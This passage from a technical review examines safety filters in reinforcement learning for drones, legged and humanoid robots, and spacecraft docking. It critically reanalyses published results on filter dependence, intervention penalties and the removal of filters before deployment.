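With five random seeds per task, the rollout-based filter allowed no violations during training. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline. One baseline was soft actor-critic, a widely used learning algorithm, with each run ending at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which keeps the average cost of violations within a set limit. The filtered policies' final returns matched or exceeded those of both baselines. On the Circle task, the policy trained with the rollout-based filter learned faster and reached a clearly higher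 return, probably because moving fast along the circle makes hitting the wall likely, and the filter prevented those failed runs.

These results support the recipe, but they can't confirm that the policies were optimal, because nobody knows the best safe return on either task. The rollout-based filter also had favourable conditions, since it presumably ran its forecasts in the same simulator as the task and so had no model error.

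Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues scored their drone policies with the filter on and off. The drone had to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, and a perfect run would have scored 250. Policies trained without a filter or penalty scored 222 without the filter and 200 with it. Policies trained with the filter and a moderate penalty for its corrections scored 214 with the filter and only 31 without it. When the penalty was ten times as large, policies scored 211 in both cases, but the drone still violated its constraints without the filter. The score of 222 is consistent with the theorem, which compares a filtered policy only with other safe policies, because the unfiltered policies earned part of that score by flying outside the permitted area.

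### A touchdown game between robots

A robot with an opponent has a harder problem, because a cautious policy may be safe and still lose. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a game between two Unitree Go2s, four-legged robots about the size of a dog. Each robot tries to reach the other's touchdown line first on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The robot that was closing in faster counts as the cause.

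Wu and colleagues extended the theorem to such games. Each robot gets a perfect filter that keeps it safe whatever the opponent does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player can do better by changing only its own. If training finds an equilibrium of the filtered game, the same pair, run through the same filters, is also an equilibrium of the original game among safe policies. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy, it could have proposed those actions in the filtered game. The filter would have let them through, so the original pair could not have been an equilibrium. The result doesn't cover an opponent that would act unsafely to win.

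Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the game policies behind that filter, without penalizing interventions or giving the policies any information about how the filter works. For comparison, they trained policies without the filter using four other methods. Early termination ends a training run at the first violation, a second method subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward, the third is CPO, and the Lagrangian method adjusts its penalty during training to meet a budget.

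They then entered these four kinds of policy in the tournament twice, once as trained and once with S2C's filter added. The policies played the symmetric game described above and an asymmetric one, in which an attacker must reach a line before time runs out. In the table, an arrow shows the change from adding the filter, and a safe run is one without a violation.

| Training method | Asymmetric: wins (%) | Asymmetric: safe runs (%) | Symmetric: wins (%) | Symmetric: safe runs (%) |
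|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C, filter throughout | 77.5 | 87.9 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Early termination | 68.1 → 46.0 | 69.7 → 69.1 | 56.0 → 51.3 | 84.2 → 87.6 |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4 → 41.6 | 68.9 → 76.6 | 52.8 → 53.5 | 75.9 → 89.2 |
| CPO | 22.3 → 30.6 | 46.9 → 71.4 | 37.6 → 40.5 | 65.3 → 84.3 |
| Lagrangian | 63.0 → 49.5 | 67.6 → 75.7 | 37.2 → 44.6 | 69.1 → 91.5 |

In the asymmetric game, adding the filter hurt the three stronger baselines and helped the weakest, CPO. The CPO policies had been violating a safety rule in more than half of their games, so they had a lot to gain from a filter. The early-termination policies' win rate fell by 22 percentage points, and they became no safer. Wu and colleagues attribute such losses to policies repeatedly proposing unsafe actions, which makes the filter intervene so often that the robot plays worse.

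With the same filter, the early-termination policies had a safe run 69% of the time and S2C's policies 88%. A perfect filter would make both figures 100%, but with a learned filter, safety also depends on how often and in which situations the policy relies on the filter, as in the calculations for aircraft. In the symmetric game, however, the Lagrangian policies were slightly safer than S2C's when both used the filter, so training with the filter does not always give the highest safe rate.

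Because the tournament included policies with no filter, it also tested S2C against reckless opponents, which the theorem does not cover. In the symmetric game, the strongest opponent's wins against S2C exceeded its losses by 11% of games played. The strongest opponents of the other methods had margins of 54% to 75%.

The robots also played the asymmetric game against a human, ten times in each role. S2C scored in seven attacks and held out until time ran out in seven defences, while early termination did so in five attacks and six defences. Ten games per role are too few to show which of those two methods is better. CPO's defender had no violations, but it never stopped the human from scoring, so a robot can have a high safe rate just because it stayed out of the way.

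It would have been useful for the tournament to include the S2C policy without its filter. Training didn't penalize interventions, so the policy may well have come to depend on the filter, but these games can't show whether it did.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from training with the filter on. On a version of the Circle task, their policies earned an average return of 19.2 with no violations. When the filter was applied only after training, the return fell to 9.0 and the safe rate to 98.4%. Part of that loss may be due to the filter having learned from worse data in the second case. Their method also kept a simulated humanoid with 29 joints out of a protected area in 99.95% of walking runs, while achieving 97% of the unfiltered return.

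Zhang and colleagues cite Oh and colleagues' theorem as the reason for their design, but add that the theorem gives no guarantee for a learned filter. In another test, they shoved the humanoid at the start of each run, sometimes so hard that it may have had no safe action left. A perfect filter is undefined in such a state, but their filter still picks the action with the least predicted harm, and the robot learned to fall away from the protected area. It stayed out of the area in 85% of those runs.

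### When the filter stays on but does not work

Keeping the training filter is of little use if the filter doesn't restrain the machine. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, built a barrier filter from data, without equations of motion. The Koopman method describes a complicated machine by linear equations in a larger set of features, which keeps the filter's optimisation simple. Because the linear model is approximate, they measured its error on separate data and added a margin ρ that covered 95% of the errors. With their settings, each action had to satisfy

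predicted next h ≥ 0.1h + ρ

where h is positive in safe states, as before. If no available action satisfies this, the program relaxes the condition and executes an action anyway. The control loop keeps running, but the safety guarantee no longer applies.

On two tasks with a cart balancing a pole, ρ was about 0.001 and the filter always kept the cart within its permitted stretch of track. Policies trained without a filter were outside it 23% and 35% of the time. The filtered policies' returns were about the same or slightly higher. On the task where the cart had to follow a moving target, the filter corrected the trained policy in only about one step in 5,000.

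For a simulated drone with a minimum altitude, h had to include vertical speed as well as height. Thrust changes a drone's speed before its height, so a filter that checked only height one step ahead had almost no influence. Adding vertical speed to h made the filter's influence about 40 times as large. In a path-following task, violations then fell from 12.5% of steps to 0.4%, but the return also fell, from 196 to 171.

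The filter failed on two running robots with a speed limit, the two-legged Walker and the HalfCheetah. Their speed jumps whenever a foot hits the ground, and the linear model could not predict these jumps. The margin ρ rose to 0.7 for the Walker and 1.8 for the HalfCheetah, which the motors often could not satisfy. The Walker broke the speed limit in 37.0% of steps and the HalfCheetah in 82.8%. Kushwaha and Biron describe the filter as structurally inactive on both.

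Their formula makes the condition very demanding, not trivial as they suggest, once a robot is far above the limit. The Walker's speed was at times 7.8 above the limit, and the condition would then require that excess to fall below 0.1 in a single step. The program relaxes impossible demands like this, so the robot is left without a guarantee, as it would be if the condition were trivial.

The failing filter still left the HalfCheetah's return 70% lower than without a filter, because training also penalised the policy for proposals that broke the filter's condition. The penalty discouraged fast running even when the filter corrected very little. On the Walker, a Lagrangian method without a filter broke the limit in only 3.3% of steps, and its return was slightly higher.

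Engineers can calculate ρ before training starts, and in these experiments a large value was a reliable warning. A small value is less conclusive, because ρ is calculated from data that another controller collected, and the trained policy may visit states where the model is worse. Early results can also mislead. After 150,000 training steps, the Walker appeared safe under all three filter settings that Kushwaha and Biron tried, because it had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit.

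## 880 simulated agents tested with and without their filter

The robot tournament did not test the filter-trained policy without its filter. In 2022, Hamilton and colleagues had run that test on 880 policies in small simulated tasks. They tested each trained policy with the filter on and off to see which ones had come to depend on it.

### Three tasks and four filters

In the simplest task, the policy keeps a pole within 1 radian (57 degrees) of upright for ten seconds. In the other two, a 12-kilogram spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 m from another spacecraft, and has to dock with it. One version allows movement in two dimensions (2D) and the other in three (3D). Docking means coming within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s, and arriving faster counts as a crash. The filter enforces a speed limit that depends on the distance d in metres:

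v ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205·d

The speed limit is 0.41 m/s at 100 m and 0.24 m/s at 20 m. Since 0.24 m/s is too fast for docking, a policy can stay within the limit throughout the approach and still crash.

Docking policies were trained with one of four filters, two Simplex and two CBF. Each type had an explicit version, which checks a formula worked out in advance, and an implicit version, which simulates the fallback from the predicted state.

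Two of the five training set-ups had no filter, and one of these penalised the policy for breaking the safety limits. The other three had a filter and treated its interventions in the three ways described earlier: one left them unmentioned, one penalised them, and one recorded the corrected action instead of the proposed one. Hamilton and colleagues ran everything with two learning algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is on-policy, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which is off-policy. This gave 80 combinations for docking and eight for the pole, which had only one filter and four set-ups. With ten random seeds per combination, the total was 880 agents. Each policy had 100 test runs with the filter and 100 without, so every average below covers 1,000 runs.

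### Success and speeding without the filter

Removing the implicit Simplex filter from PPO policies made no difference in the pole task, whether or not they were trained with an intervention penalty. In 2D docking, removing the filter reduced success from 92% to 34% for policies trained without the penalty and from 73% to 46% for those trained with it. In 3D docking, policies trained with the penalty succeeded 89% of the time with the filter and 92% without the filter.

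The pole result is weak evidence of independence, because the filter never intervened in those policies' final tests. The reward is highest when the pole is upright, which is also the safest position, so the policy learned to be safe by learning the task. In docking, safety and the task reward conflict. The policy earns a reward for each metre it closes, and early rewards count more than late ones, so it gains by approaching quickly.

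The table gives the PPO docking results for all four filters. The last column is the average number of one-second steps per run in which the craft broke the speed limit with the filter off.

| Task and training filter | Success without penalty, filter on → off (%) | Success with penalty, filter on → off (%) | Speeding steps with filter off: no penalty / penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, explicit Simplex | 85 → 83 | 88 → 89 | 155 / 1 |
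| 2D, implicit Simplex | 92 → 34 | 73 → 46 | 148 / 148 |
| 2D, explicit CBF | 96 → 23 | 93 → 80 | 127 / 153 |
| 2D, implicit CBF | 96 → 19 | 95 → 77 | 115 / 156 |
| 3D, explicit Simplex | 60 → 55 | 94 → 93 | 134 / 1 |
| 3D, implicit Simplex | 50 → 44 | 89 → 92 | 152 / 1 |
| 3D, explicit CBF | 68 → 54 | 89 → 89 | 133 / 6 |
| 3D, implicit CBF | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 90 / 78 |

The success rate alone can be misleading. The unpenalised policies trained with the 2D explicit Simplex filter docked almost as often without it, but they broke the speed limit in 155 of 230 steps. The clearest example is the unpenalised policies trained with the 2D explicit CBF filter, which relied on the filter for nearly all their braking. With the filter on, an average run took 327 steps and the filter intervened in 288 of them. With it off, the craft arrived after 137 steps and exceeded the limit in 127 of them.

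### How much depends on the seed

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes become dependent on the filter, and they attribute the outcome to the random seed. As evidence that some policies did not become dependent, they cite the larger standard deviations in the groups that lost performance. This argument doesn't work for success rates, because each run either succeeds or fails. A group with 34% success has a standard deviation of 0.47 whether a third of its policies always succeed or every policy succeeds a third of the time.

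In 2D docking with the implicit Simplex filter and the penalty, the average return fell from 1.8 with the filter on to −18.0 with it off, where the standard deviation was 5.2. If even one of the ten policies had kept an average return of 2, the standard deviation would have been at least 6.7, so the returns of all ten must have fallen sharply. Without the penalty, the returns varied more, and up to two of the ten policies could have kept their returns.

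The policies trained with neither filter nor penalty give better evidence of the role of chance. Hamilton and colleagues trained four groups of these for 2D docking, one to compare with each filter. All four were trained in the same way, but their success rates without a filter were 47%, 37%, 27% and 20%. Chance may therefore explain differences of 20 percentage points between rows of the table, though it is unlikely to explain a difference between one speeding step and 150.

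These groups also give reason to doubt that training with a filter causes the dependence. The group that succeeded 27% of the time alone had never trained with a filter, yet it reached 73% when tested with the implicit Simplex filter, a gap of 46 points. Policies trained with that filter and no penalty succeeded 34% of the time alone, slightly more often than the group trained without one. The on/off test therefore measures how much a policy needs the filter, but showing whether training created that need requires a comparison with policies trained without a filter. In 2D docking, much of the problem was that nothing in the reward discouraged speeding.

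The group's later summary is more definite than the original answer. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) write that agents will become dependent on the filter unless the reward reinforces safe behaviour, for example by penalising interventions. They cite the same 880-agent study, so the stronger wording is not based on new experiments.

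### The size of the penalty

The table partly supports the conclusion that a penalty makes dependence less likely. In 3D, the penalty almost eliminated speeding with three of the four filters. In 2D, it raised unaided success with every filter, but with three of them the craft still exceeded the speed limit for about 150 steps per run.

One likely reason is that the penalty was tiny. Each step with an intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, while each metre closer to the target added 0.0125, so moving eight centimetres closer offset an intervention. Policies trained with a penalty but no filter lost at least 0.1 for every speeding step, a hundred times as much. Hamilton and colleagues tried only one intervention penalty for docking and left the effect of its size to future work. In his dissertation, *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), Hamilton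 also asks what would happen if the penalty grew with the severity of the violation.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues later tested both ideas on their simulated drone, with a penalty that grew with the size of the correction and four different weights. The average returns, out of a possible 250, were:

| Penalty weight | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
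| 100 | 202 | 202 |

The policies learned to fly the course without the filter at some penalty weight between 1 and 10. At a weight of 10, their returns still varied much more without the filter (standard deviation 50) than with it (14). The largest weight reduced the standard deviation without the filter to 19 but also lowered performance somewhat. Larger penalties also reduced constraint violations with the filter off, though no weight eliminated them. A large enough penalty can thus remove most of the policies' reliance on the filter for performance, but some reliance for safety remains. Yang and colleagues also found that policies trained with a filter alone did much worse without it in a simulated navigation task with obstacles.

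### Why explicit Simplex came out best

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit Simplex filter for training, and the results in the table support this. Policies trained with this filter and the penalty docked in about 90% of unaided runs and exceeded the speed limit for only about one step per run, in both 2D and 3D. They attribute this to the Simplex filter intervening only at the last moment, which lets the policy explore more freely and collect more varied data. A CBF filter starts correcting earlier and restricts what the policy can try.

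The scores suggest another explanation: this filter let the craft speed. In 2D, unpenalised policies trained with the explicit Simplex filter had an average return of −22.5 with the filter on. Only the speeding penalty, which the researchers included when scoring every test, is large enough to explain that. At 0.1 per step, the craft must have been over the limit for roughly 240 of the 349 steps. If the penalised policies also received this penalty in training, they had a much stronger reason to slow down than the 0.001 penalty for an intervention. The implicit Simplex filter held the craft to the limit in 2D, so policies there would have received only the small penalty. In 3D it let unpenalised policies speed, and the penalised ones learned to manage without the filter. It is unclear from the paper whether training applied both penalties, so this is a conjecture. If it is right, the advantage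 came from a flaw in the filter combined with a larger penalty, and an engineer could get the same effect from a sound filter by raising the intervention penalty.

### Corrected actions, SAC, and penalties without a filter

Recording the corrected action worked badly with PPO. These policies almost never docked, even with the filter on, and they were the only group that clearly lost performance on the pole task. Without the filter, the pole fell after an average of 65 out of 200 steps. Phan and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure with their pendulum. SAC policies trained on corrected actions kept the pole up in every run, with and without the filter, which fits the expectation that off-policy algorithms are better at handling actions that did not come from the policy being trained.

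Hamilton and colleagues also report that dependence on the filter was more common with PPO than with SAC. The docking results are a poor basis for comparison because SAC barely learned to dock. Its best group succeeded in only 11% of runs, so its success rate could not fall much when the filter was removed. But its returns often dropped sharply without the filter, for example from 0.4 to −47 in 2D docking with the implicit Simplex filter and the penalty. The researchers note that the reward values had been chosen with PPO in mind.

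Their most general recommendation is to train without a filter and penalise violations, if violations during training are acceptable. The PPO results support this for safety. In all eight docking groups, policies trained this way broke the speed limit for only about one step per run when tested without a filter. Their success rates were less impressive, at 68% to 93%, and policies trained with both a filter and a penalty matched or beat them in six of the eight comparisons. Because the penalties differed a hundredfold, it is hard to say how much of the safety advantage came from training without a filter.

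All of these results come from tasks with two to six state variables and networks with two layers of 64 neurons. Hamilton and colleagues expected trends that appeared in all three of their tasks to hold in more complex ones. But the results differ even between 2D and 3D docking, which have almost the same physics, so applying any particular percentage to a real machine would be risky.

### Why a test with the filter on can't reveal dependence

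In 2D docking, the two groups that succeeded most often with the filter on (both 96%) succeeded least often with it off (23% and 19%). Choosing a policy by its filtered score would have meant picking from one of the groups most dependent on the filter. Because of action aliasing, a policy that slows down by itself and one that relies on the filter to brake can produce the same flight with the filter on.

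In 3D, the implicit CBF filter intervened in practically every step. With it on, policies trained under all three recording schemes had the same average return to four decimal places, so the policies had no measurable influence on the flight. The filter could also hide a policy's competence. Policies trained with a penalty and no filter docked in 80% of runs on their own, but in only 3% when the filter was added.

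Later spacecraft studies have often tested policies only with the filter on. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained policies to fly around another craft and inspect it under limits on speed, distance, orientation, temperature and power. Policies trained with a filter broke a limit 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.7% for those trained without one, and used 46% more fuel. But the researchers tested each policy only in the configuration it had trained in. They also trained on the actions the filter rejected and did not penalize interventions, the same method that had led Hamilton and colleagues' policies to break the speed limit. The 0.2% is therefore the rate for the policy and filter together, and the rate without the filter could be far higher.

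Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, also report no comparison with their safety filter off. They flew a network trained by reinforcement learning on a small satellite in orbit. The network had to point a sensor at a target while keeping the Sun at least 45 degrees away, and it turned the sensor aside when the Sun came too close. Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with flight hardware. They recommend safety filters during training, testing and operation, but leave the analysis of the filter's performance to future work.

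If a test without the filter would be too dangerous on the real machine, engineers can run it in simulation, as Hamilton and colleagues did. They can also get some warning from the intervention log of ordinary filtered runs. In 2D docking, the penalised policies that needed about one intervention per run broke the speed limit for about one step without the filter, while those that needed 100 to 200 broke it for about 150 steps. A nearly empty log is weaker evidence about rare failures. One group of SAC policies on the pole needed only 37 interventions in 1,000 runs. Without the filter, the group's average run length implies exactly one fall in 1,000 runs, after seven steps. A tester who ran a single policy 100 times could easily have missed that fall.

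## Removing the filter to save computation: a humanoid robot and drone teams

A simulator can run almost any safety filter because it has the exact position of every object and can pause until the filter responds. A real robot doesn't have exact positions and can't pause, so some engineers use the filter as a *training scaffold* and remove it before deployment. Many of the 880 agents in the earlier study became less successful or less safe without their filters, so a scaffold is only useful if the policy also learns to avoid unsafe actions itself. Two research groups have designed training methods to teach this, one for a humanoid robot and the other for teams of drones.

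### Teaching a humanoid to do without its filter

Yang and colleagues tested CBF-RL on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 m tall. They ran no filter on it because its computing power is limited and its position estimates are noisy. A barrier filter calculates its correction from the clearance h, so an error in the estimated position directly affects the robot's movement. If the filter permits an approach speed of 2h, a distance reading that is 10 cm too long lets the robot approach 0.2 m/s too fast.

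In training, the simulator supplies exact positions and CBF-RL does use a filter. For walking around obstacles, the method treats the robot as a point whose velocity v the policy chooses. Here h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, less the radii of the robot and the obstacle, and a is the direction pointing straight away from the obstacle. The barrier condition a·v ≥ −αh limits how fast the robot may approach. Because there is only one condition, a formula gives the nearest safe velocity:

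F(v) = v if a·v ≥ −αh

F(v) = v + (−αh − a·v)·a otherwise

Suppose the clearance is 0.5 m and α is 2 per second, so the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s. If the policy outputs a velocity of 1.5 m/s towards the obstacle and 0.5 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the approach to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. This takes only a few multiplications, which matters when 4,096 simulated robots train at once.

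The filter alone would cause action aliasing, so CBF-RL adds a barrier reward that depends on the velocity the policy proposed:

r = min(a·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − F(v)‖²/σ²) − 1

Both parts are zero for a safe proposal. In the example, the proposal breaks the condition by 0.5 m/s, so the first part is −0.5. With σ = 0.5, the second part is −0.63. Yang and colleagues gave this reward a weight of 100 in their navigation test, so a violation of this size would lower the total reward by 113 points, while a step at full speed towards the goal added 20. The intervention penalty in the docking study was far smaller.

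Yang and colleagues also prove that a filter designed for continuous time stays nearly safe in a simulator that advances in small time steps. The proof covers the robot only while the filter is running. According to *HULK* (2026), which describes a humanoid trained with the same method, the filter's guarantee doesn't apply to the policy once the filter is removed.

### How much of the safety remained

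The navigation test used a simulated point robot that had to reach a goal without hitting walls or randomly placed obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained it in four ways and measured success in 1,000 random environments.

| Training | Success with filter (%) | Success without filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
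| Neither | not tested | 51.4 |

With the filter on, the two policies that had trained behind it were practically equal. Without it, they were 54 percentage points apart.

The docking study left open whether training with a filter makes a policy depend on it. Here, the policy trained with only the filter did clearly worse than the one with no safety training, probably because it had never experienced a collision. Yang and colleagues report one success rate per method and no spread between training runs, so chance may account for some of the 13-point gap.

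The barrier reward accounts for most of the success that remained after the filter was removed. On its own, the reward raised success from 51.4% to 91.9%. Adding the filter during training raised it by only another 0.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The training filter helped more when random disturbances pushed the robot, with success of 91.7% for the combined method and 87.6% for the reward alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training, but CBF-RL trains in simulation, where collisions do no damage.

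Even for the best policy, removal had a price. Its failure rate rose from 1.0% to 7.3%.

Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, tested a similar barrier reward on a simulated robot moving through a crowd, with 500 runs per condition. Among 20 moving obstacles, the robot succeeded in 80.6% of runs after ordinary training and in 84.4% with the barrier reward, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a filter to the ordinary policy raised success to 89.2%, and using both gave 90.2%. The reward had less room to improve results here because the ordinary policy already avoided most collisions, whereas the one in the CBF-RL test failed almost half the time. Kim attributes the collisions that still happened with the filter partly to constraints that conflict when several obstacles close in and the robot's speed is limited.

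### Stairs, obstacles and a thrown ball

Stair climbing on the real G1 is the best case for removing the filter. The barrier for this task is the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next riser, the vertical face of a step, which keeps the robot from stubbing its toe. The simulator has the position of every riser. The real robot had no terrain sensing and could judge the stairs only from the motion of its own joints and body, so an onboard filter could not have computed h. The policy still climbed wooden stairs with 14 cm risers and two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors. On 30 cm risers, a policy trained without CBF-RL clipped its feet and stumbled, while the CBF-RL policy climbed up and down. Yang and colleagues show individual runs but don't report how many they attempted, so a failure rate can't be calculated.

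The case for removing the filter to save computation is weaker for obstacle avoidance. The G1 located obstacles with a depth camera and adjusted its speed and direction when its commands would have led to a collision. A filter would need the same obstacle positions, and the formula for F(v) is trivial to compute. Five months earlier, much the same group had run a more elaborate filter on the same type of robot. That filter, described in *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025), used a laser scanner and a small onboard computer to correct velocity commands 100 times a second, and the robot walked safely among pedestrians. Because the robot didn't follow commands exactly, the researchers trained a network on about six minutes of recorded walking to predict the gap between commanded and actual motion. With a standard filter that ignored this gap, the robot either hit the obstacle or took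 almost twice as long to get past it.

Filtering individual joints is harder than filtering walking speed because it requires a model of the whole body. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) reports a joint-level filter on the Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints, and identifies the imperfect model as a particular difficulty.

A later study, *PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026), tested the sensing argument directly by training a G1 humanoid to dodge balls that reach it in about 0.6 seconds. The policy received a depth image of only 16 by 9 pixels, while the filter needed the ball's exact position and velocity. The researchers could supply these in simulation, where the best policy without a filter dodged 90% of single throws using the robot's fixed camera, and a policy with a filter dodged 97%. When the robot had to recover between throws,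 the figures were 89% and 90%. The real robot can't measure the ball well enough to run this filter, so the researchers deployed the policy alone, and it dodged 19 of 20 balls thrown by hand. With so few throws, the true rate of hits could be as high as 25%.

Training a policy so that the filter can be removed also works less well when the policy lacks information. In the dodgeball study, the researchers trained one policy with a stricter barrier that covered the whole body. Without the filter, it dodged only 76% of repeated throws, compared with 86% for a policy trained with no barrier. The researchers suspect that it couldn't learn to satisfy the barrier because it could barely observe the barrier's inputs.

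### Drone teams and the cost of a joint filter

Gadipudi and colleagues timed a joint filter for simulated drones that must choose an action every 50 ms. The filter took 0.3 ms for three drones and 16.9 ms for twenty, about a third of the 50 ms. These times exclude collecting every drone's state and proposed action. Their policy took 0.6 ms per drone at any team size. Each drone ran its own copy of the policy and used only what it could sense within about 3 m.

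The joint filter prevented all collisions in training, but the policy trained with ordinary soft actor-critic learned very little about avoiding them. With three drones and four obstacles, it collided in 98% of episodes when run without the filter, even though every drone reached its goal.

CBF-RL didn't solve the problem for teams. In the same setting, policies trained with its barrier reward collided in 44% of episodes without the filter, and only 11% of the drones reached their goals. The goal rate was still 13% or less with the filter on, so removing the filter didn't cause the low rate. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that every route through a crowded crossing approaches something, and the reward penalises that. They tried only three weights for the reward, with one random seed each, so better tuning might help.

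The method proposed for drone teams uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values only for actions that the drones executed. The policy imitates those actions, giving more weight to the ones that worked better than usual. The critic therefore does not have to evaluate unsafe proposals whose consequences were never observed because the filter intervened.

Filtered flights still contain almost no near-collisions, so the second part of the method creates them artificially. At each update, the algorithm builds 256 states, many with drones heading towards a nearby obstacle, wall or other drone. In each state, the filter corrects the action of a simple controller that flies towards the goal, and the algorithm trains the policy to output the corrected action. Gadipudi and colleagues call this *distillation*. No drone executes these actions, so this training can't cause a collision.

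The drone policies were trained with three drones and four obstacles, then tested without a filter both in that setting and with sixteen drones and two obstacles.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision, 3 drones (%) | Episodes with a collision, 16 drones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3 | 100 |
| IQL | 8.0 | 100 |
| Distillation only | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Soft actor-critic and distillation | 0.0 | 13.0 |
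| IQL and distillation | 0.0 | 7.0 |

Distillation accounted for most of the policy's performance. Adding IQL raised the share of drones in the larger team that reached their goals from 92.6% to 99.6%, but it also made collisions more frequent.

### A bound on the violation

Gadipudi and colleagues prove a limit on how far their policy can cross the safety margin. Let ν be the amount by which the policy breaks the filter's condition dh/dt ≥ −αh, or zero if it obeys. For drones that can change velocity instantly, one time step of length Δt gives

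next h ≥ (1 − αΔt)·h − Δt·ν

When h is negative, the filter's condition requires the drone to back out of the margin, so the effect of earlier errors fades as new ones occur. With the paper's values of α = 3 per second and Δt = 0.05 s, 15% of any overshoot disappears at each step. If ν never exceeds ν̄, the overshoot stops growing once this decay offsets the new errors, so h never falls below −ν̄/α. The margin around obstacles is 7.5 cm, so a drone that starts safely can't hit one as long as ν stays below 3 × 0.075 = 0.225 m/s. Distillation helps keep ν small because, for an obstacle, ν is at most the difference between the policy's velocity and the filter's.

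That difference is known only for the states used in distillation. To get a collision probability, Gadipudi and colleagues have to assume coverage, meaning that the deployed policy visits no region of states more than C times as often as distillation sampled it. The probability of being in collision with a given obstacle at a given step is then at most

C × (average of ν²) / (αρ)²

where ρ is the 7.5 cm margin. For one group of policies trained with five drones and four obstacles, the root-mean-square violation was about 0.05 m/s. With C = 1, the bound is (0.05/0.225)², or about 5% per step. An episode can last 1,000 steps, and adding up the bound over that many steps gives far more than 100%, which says nothing about the episode. In tests, these policies collided in 0.7% of episodes. The theorem explains why a smaller distillation loss should make the policy safer, but the numbers are much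 too loose to certify one.

Real drones can't change velocity instantly. Gadipudi and colleagues derived a similar bound for drones that control their acceleration, but the error from using discrete time steps can use up nearly the whole margin, so they rely on tests for these drones.

### What 1,800 episodes without a collision show

Policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without the filter. Their collision rate is therefore below about 3/1,800, or 0.17% per episode, at 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for failure-free flying hours.

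This figure is an average over 18 policies, from three training runs in each of six settings, with 100 episodes per policy. An engineer would deploy only one policy, and 100 episodes without a collision show only that its collision rate is below about 3% per episode. Each episode lasts at most 50 seconds, so the 1,800 episodes total no more than 25 hours. Even 25 hours without a collision would not rule out a rate of about one every eight hours, which is more than a hundred times what certifiers usually allow for minor failures.

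Gadipudi and colleagues ran the same number of episodes with policies that received the full scene instead of local measurements. These policies collided in about 49 episodes, nearly all with three drones and four obstacles, because they cut through narrow gaps between obstacles. The policies with local measurements waited instead, and some of their drones ran out of time. The collision-free result therefore applies to only one version of the method, and the bound gave no reason to expect that version to be safer.

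### Larger teams and real flights

Policies trained with three drones had no collisions in simulated teams of up to eight. With random starts and goals, they collided in fewer than 1% of episodes with up to sixteen drones and in 3.3% with twenty. Larger teams put the drones into crowded states that were rare in training. In one group of policies, the average difference between the policy's action and the filter's was more than four times as large with sixteen drones as with three.

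Tests with three drones did not reveal these failures. When Gadipudi and colleagues varied the weight on distillation, all the resulting policies had zero collisions in 300 episodes with three drones. With sixteen drones, their collision rates ranged from 1.3% to 36%. This weakens the argument about computing time, because removing the joint filter saves little time for small teams, where the policy was safe without it, and much more for large teams, where the policy sometimes failed.

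The researchers also flew three or five small Crazyflie quadrotors without a filter, in a scaled-down arena at half the speed used in simulation. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones met in a narrow opening between obstacles, and the policy steered them together until they touched. The drones had followed their commands accurately, so the fault was in the policy.

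### Would a cheaper filter have been enough?

Even the joint filter would have added little computation on those flights. A laptop already received every drone's position from a motion-capture system and computed all their actions, with 100 ms for each step. In the timing test, the filter took 0.3 ms for three drones, about as long as the laptop took to run the policy for all three. The filter might well have stopped the two drones from touching.

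Computing time would become a problem in bigger teams. The filter's computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of drone pairs as the team went from three drones to twenty. If that continued, the filter would take up the whole 50 ms at about 34 drones.

One way to avoid this is to divide the filter among the drones. Suppose two drones are 0.4 m outside their safety margin and α is 3. The joint filter lets them approach each other at up to 1.2 m/s. If each drone instead limits its own approach to 0.6 m/s, their combined speed still can't exceed 1.2 m/s, and neither needs information about the other's planned motion. This is sometimes more cautious than necessary, because a drone approaching a hovering neighbour must still keep to 0.6 m/s. *GJK-CBF* (2026) describes this kind of split for robots of various shapes. In a team of twenty, each robot handles only its own 19 pair constraints.

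Gadipudi and colleagues prove that the split is valid for their simpler drones and use it as a penalty in training. Their policy already receives the clearance and direction to each neighbour within range, which is all a drone needs to check its own half of the constraint. A filter on each drone would therefore need no extra sensing, unlike the filters for stairs and dodgeball. They didn't test such a filter, but they plan to have drones monitor their own violations.

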